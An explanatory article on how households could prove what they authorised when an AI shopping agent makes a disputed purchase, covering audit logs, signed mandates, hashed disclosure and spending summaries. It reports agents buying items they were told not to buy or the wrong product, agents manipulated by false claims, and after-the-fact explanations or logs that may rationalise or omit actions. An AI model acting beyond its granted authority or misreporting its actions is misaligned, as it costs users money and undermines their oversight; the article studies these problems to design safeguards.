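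The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. *Hearsay* (2026), a paper on auditing the records that agent software writes, points out that a log of an agent's words proves that the agent produced them but not that they're true. An explanation the agent gives in April for a purchase in March is weaker still. Brandes wants companies to record their reasons when they make a decision, because a reader can't tell an accurate account written afterwards from a rationalisation.

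A logged approval also may not prove that permission was granted. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's policy lets its agent send an email with an attachment outside the firm only after a person approves a permission for that email. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of granting one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete, and that the confirmation is evidence only of what the interface recorded. An "approved" entry in the provider's app would be similarly weak evidence that someone in the household had approved an order.

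The records can agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose the household had asked for "dog food", but the agent had written "pet food" in the product limit it drafted, and the household had signed without noticing. The mandate, basket and receipts would match, and only the original message would show the mistake. The provider should therefore keep the household's exact words next to the version that software checks.

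Even good evidence won't get the household its money back unless a rule requires someone to repay it. In *RAILS*, De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) propose a neutral system that compares each purchase with the user's instructions before the payment becomes final. Their company is developing the system, so they benefit if the problem seems large.

A court might ask whether the agent acted within the authority the user gave it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). An instruction such as "order my regular grocery order every Sunday" gives an agent some discretion. That discretion would probably cover a different brand of dog food, but it's hard to see how it would cover cat food.

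### Connecting one company's records to another's

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, described a simpler dispute in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (August 2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The provider has the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction not to buy. The shop sees only that the agent has valid account access, which the user may have granted weeks earlier.

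Luitel would have the provider sign a record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, and states the limits the user has approved. A random reference number would accompany the task and appear in every company's records. The shop would check the limits before accepting the order, and each company would keep its records in a form that reveals later changes. AP2 already does some of this, but Luitel notes that it doesn't specify who bears a loss.

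This works well for finding one shirt, but it is harder to apply to standing spending authority, which isn't tied to a single task. The provider would need to give each grocery order its own reference number and link it to both the standing mandate and any recent message, such as the one about dog food. If the household also had to approve the limits for each order, it would again be approving every purchase.

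The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect across companies. NIST's project on agent identity, which it outlined in February, will start with agents inside organisations and may cover consumers' agents later. Gong found no common format for evidence about agents' payments.

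### Keeping the conversation private

A complete log could contain a lot that the household never meant to share. A message about groceries might mention a child's allergy or a parent's illness. Nobody should have to show a supermarket months of conversation to get $48 back.

Selective disclosure can reduce this problem. The provider logs a hash of each private detail and reveals the detail only when a dispute requires it. The other side can then check the detail against the hash. But a plain hash doesn't protect a detail that is easy to guess. An amount of up to $50 has only 5,000 possible values in cents, and a computer could try them all almost instantly. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, therefore mixes a fresh random value into each hash. Only someone with that value can open the entry, and opening one entry reveals nothing about the others.

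Whoever chooses what to reveal can leave out relevant messages. A provider might disclose "we need pet food" but not the next message, "for the dog". The household should have its own copy of the messages and the random values so that it can open the entry the provider left out.

### Who should keep the evidence

The provider may have to pay if the log shows that its agent misread a clear instruction. The provider could delete the log or, more plausibly, never record details that would count against it.

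*Hearsay* proposes a separate ledger that records everything the agent's software sends to the language model and everything the model returns. Comparing this ledger with the agent's own log exposes anything the software left out or made up. But an outside company that kept the ledger would hold all of the household's conversations, which would make the privacy problem worse.

A simpler arrangement would probably be enough for groceries. When the provider receives an instruction or mandate, it could send the household a copy and send only a hash to an outside timestamping service. The household could then prove what it had asked for, and the service would learn nothing about the request.

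Some records will still go missing. Zhao and colleagues describe a server that loses an hour of its log when a company moves its data, and they classify the affected email as "undecidable". That classification is little help to a household in a dispute. Lawmakers could instead let a missing record count against the company that should have kept it. This would sometimes be unfair to a company that lost data innocently, but the company is better able than the household to make backups.

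### A summary that someone might read

Evidence for a dispute needs to be complete, even though almost nobody needs to read it. A household checking on its agent needs a short list of things that might be wrong, and hashing every entry in a log does not help produce one.

No study has yet tested monthly summaries of agents' spending. Judging from the evidence on forgotten subscriptions, manipulated agents and open-ended permissions, a summary should probably start with these items:

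| Put first | Example | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New sellers | "First order from this pharmacy: $22" | The household can block an unwanted seller before the next order |
| New recurring charges | "Free shop membership becomes $14.99 a month on 14 April" | The household can cancel before the first charge |
| Unusual amounts | "Dog food cost $45, up from $30" | The agent may have fallen for a false claim or overlooked a cheaper bag |
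| Unused authority | "No orders from the second supermarket since December" | Removing the permission costs the household little |

None of these would catch the cat food, which came from the usual supermarket at an ordinary price, so the summary should also list any type of product the agent has bought for the first time. A bank could produce most of the other items from its own payment data, but not that one. Each item should have a link that lets the household return the goods, cancel the charge or remove the permission. The full list of purchases can go underneath.

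Many people won't read even a short summary, and something urgent, such as a free trial about to become a paid membership, shouldn't wait for the end of the month. In the overdraft trials, well-timed texts led people to act, so the provider could text people about urgent matters but not about ordinary orders.
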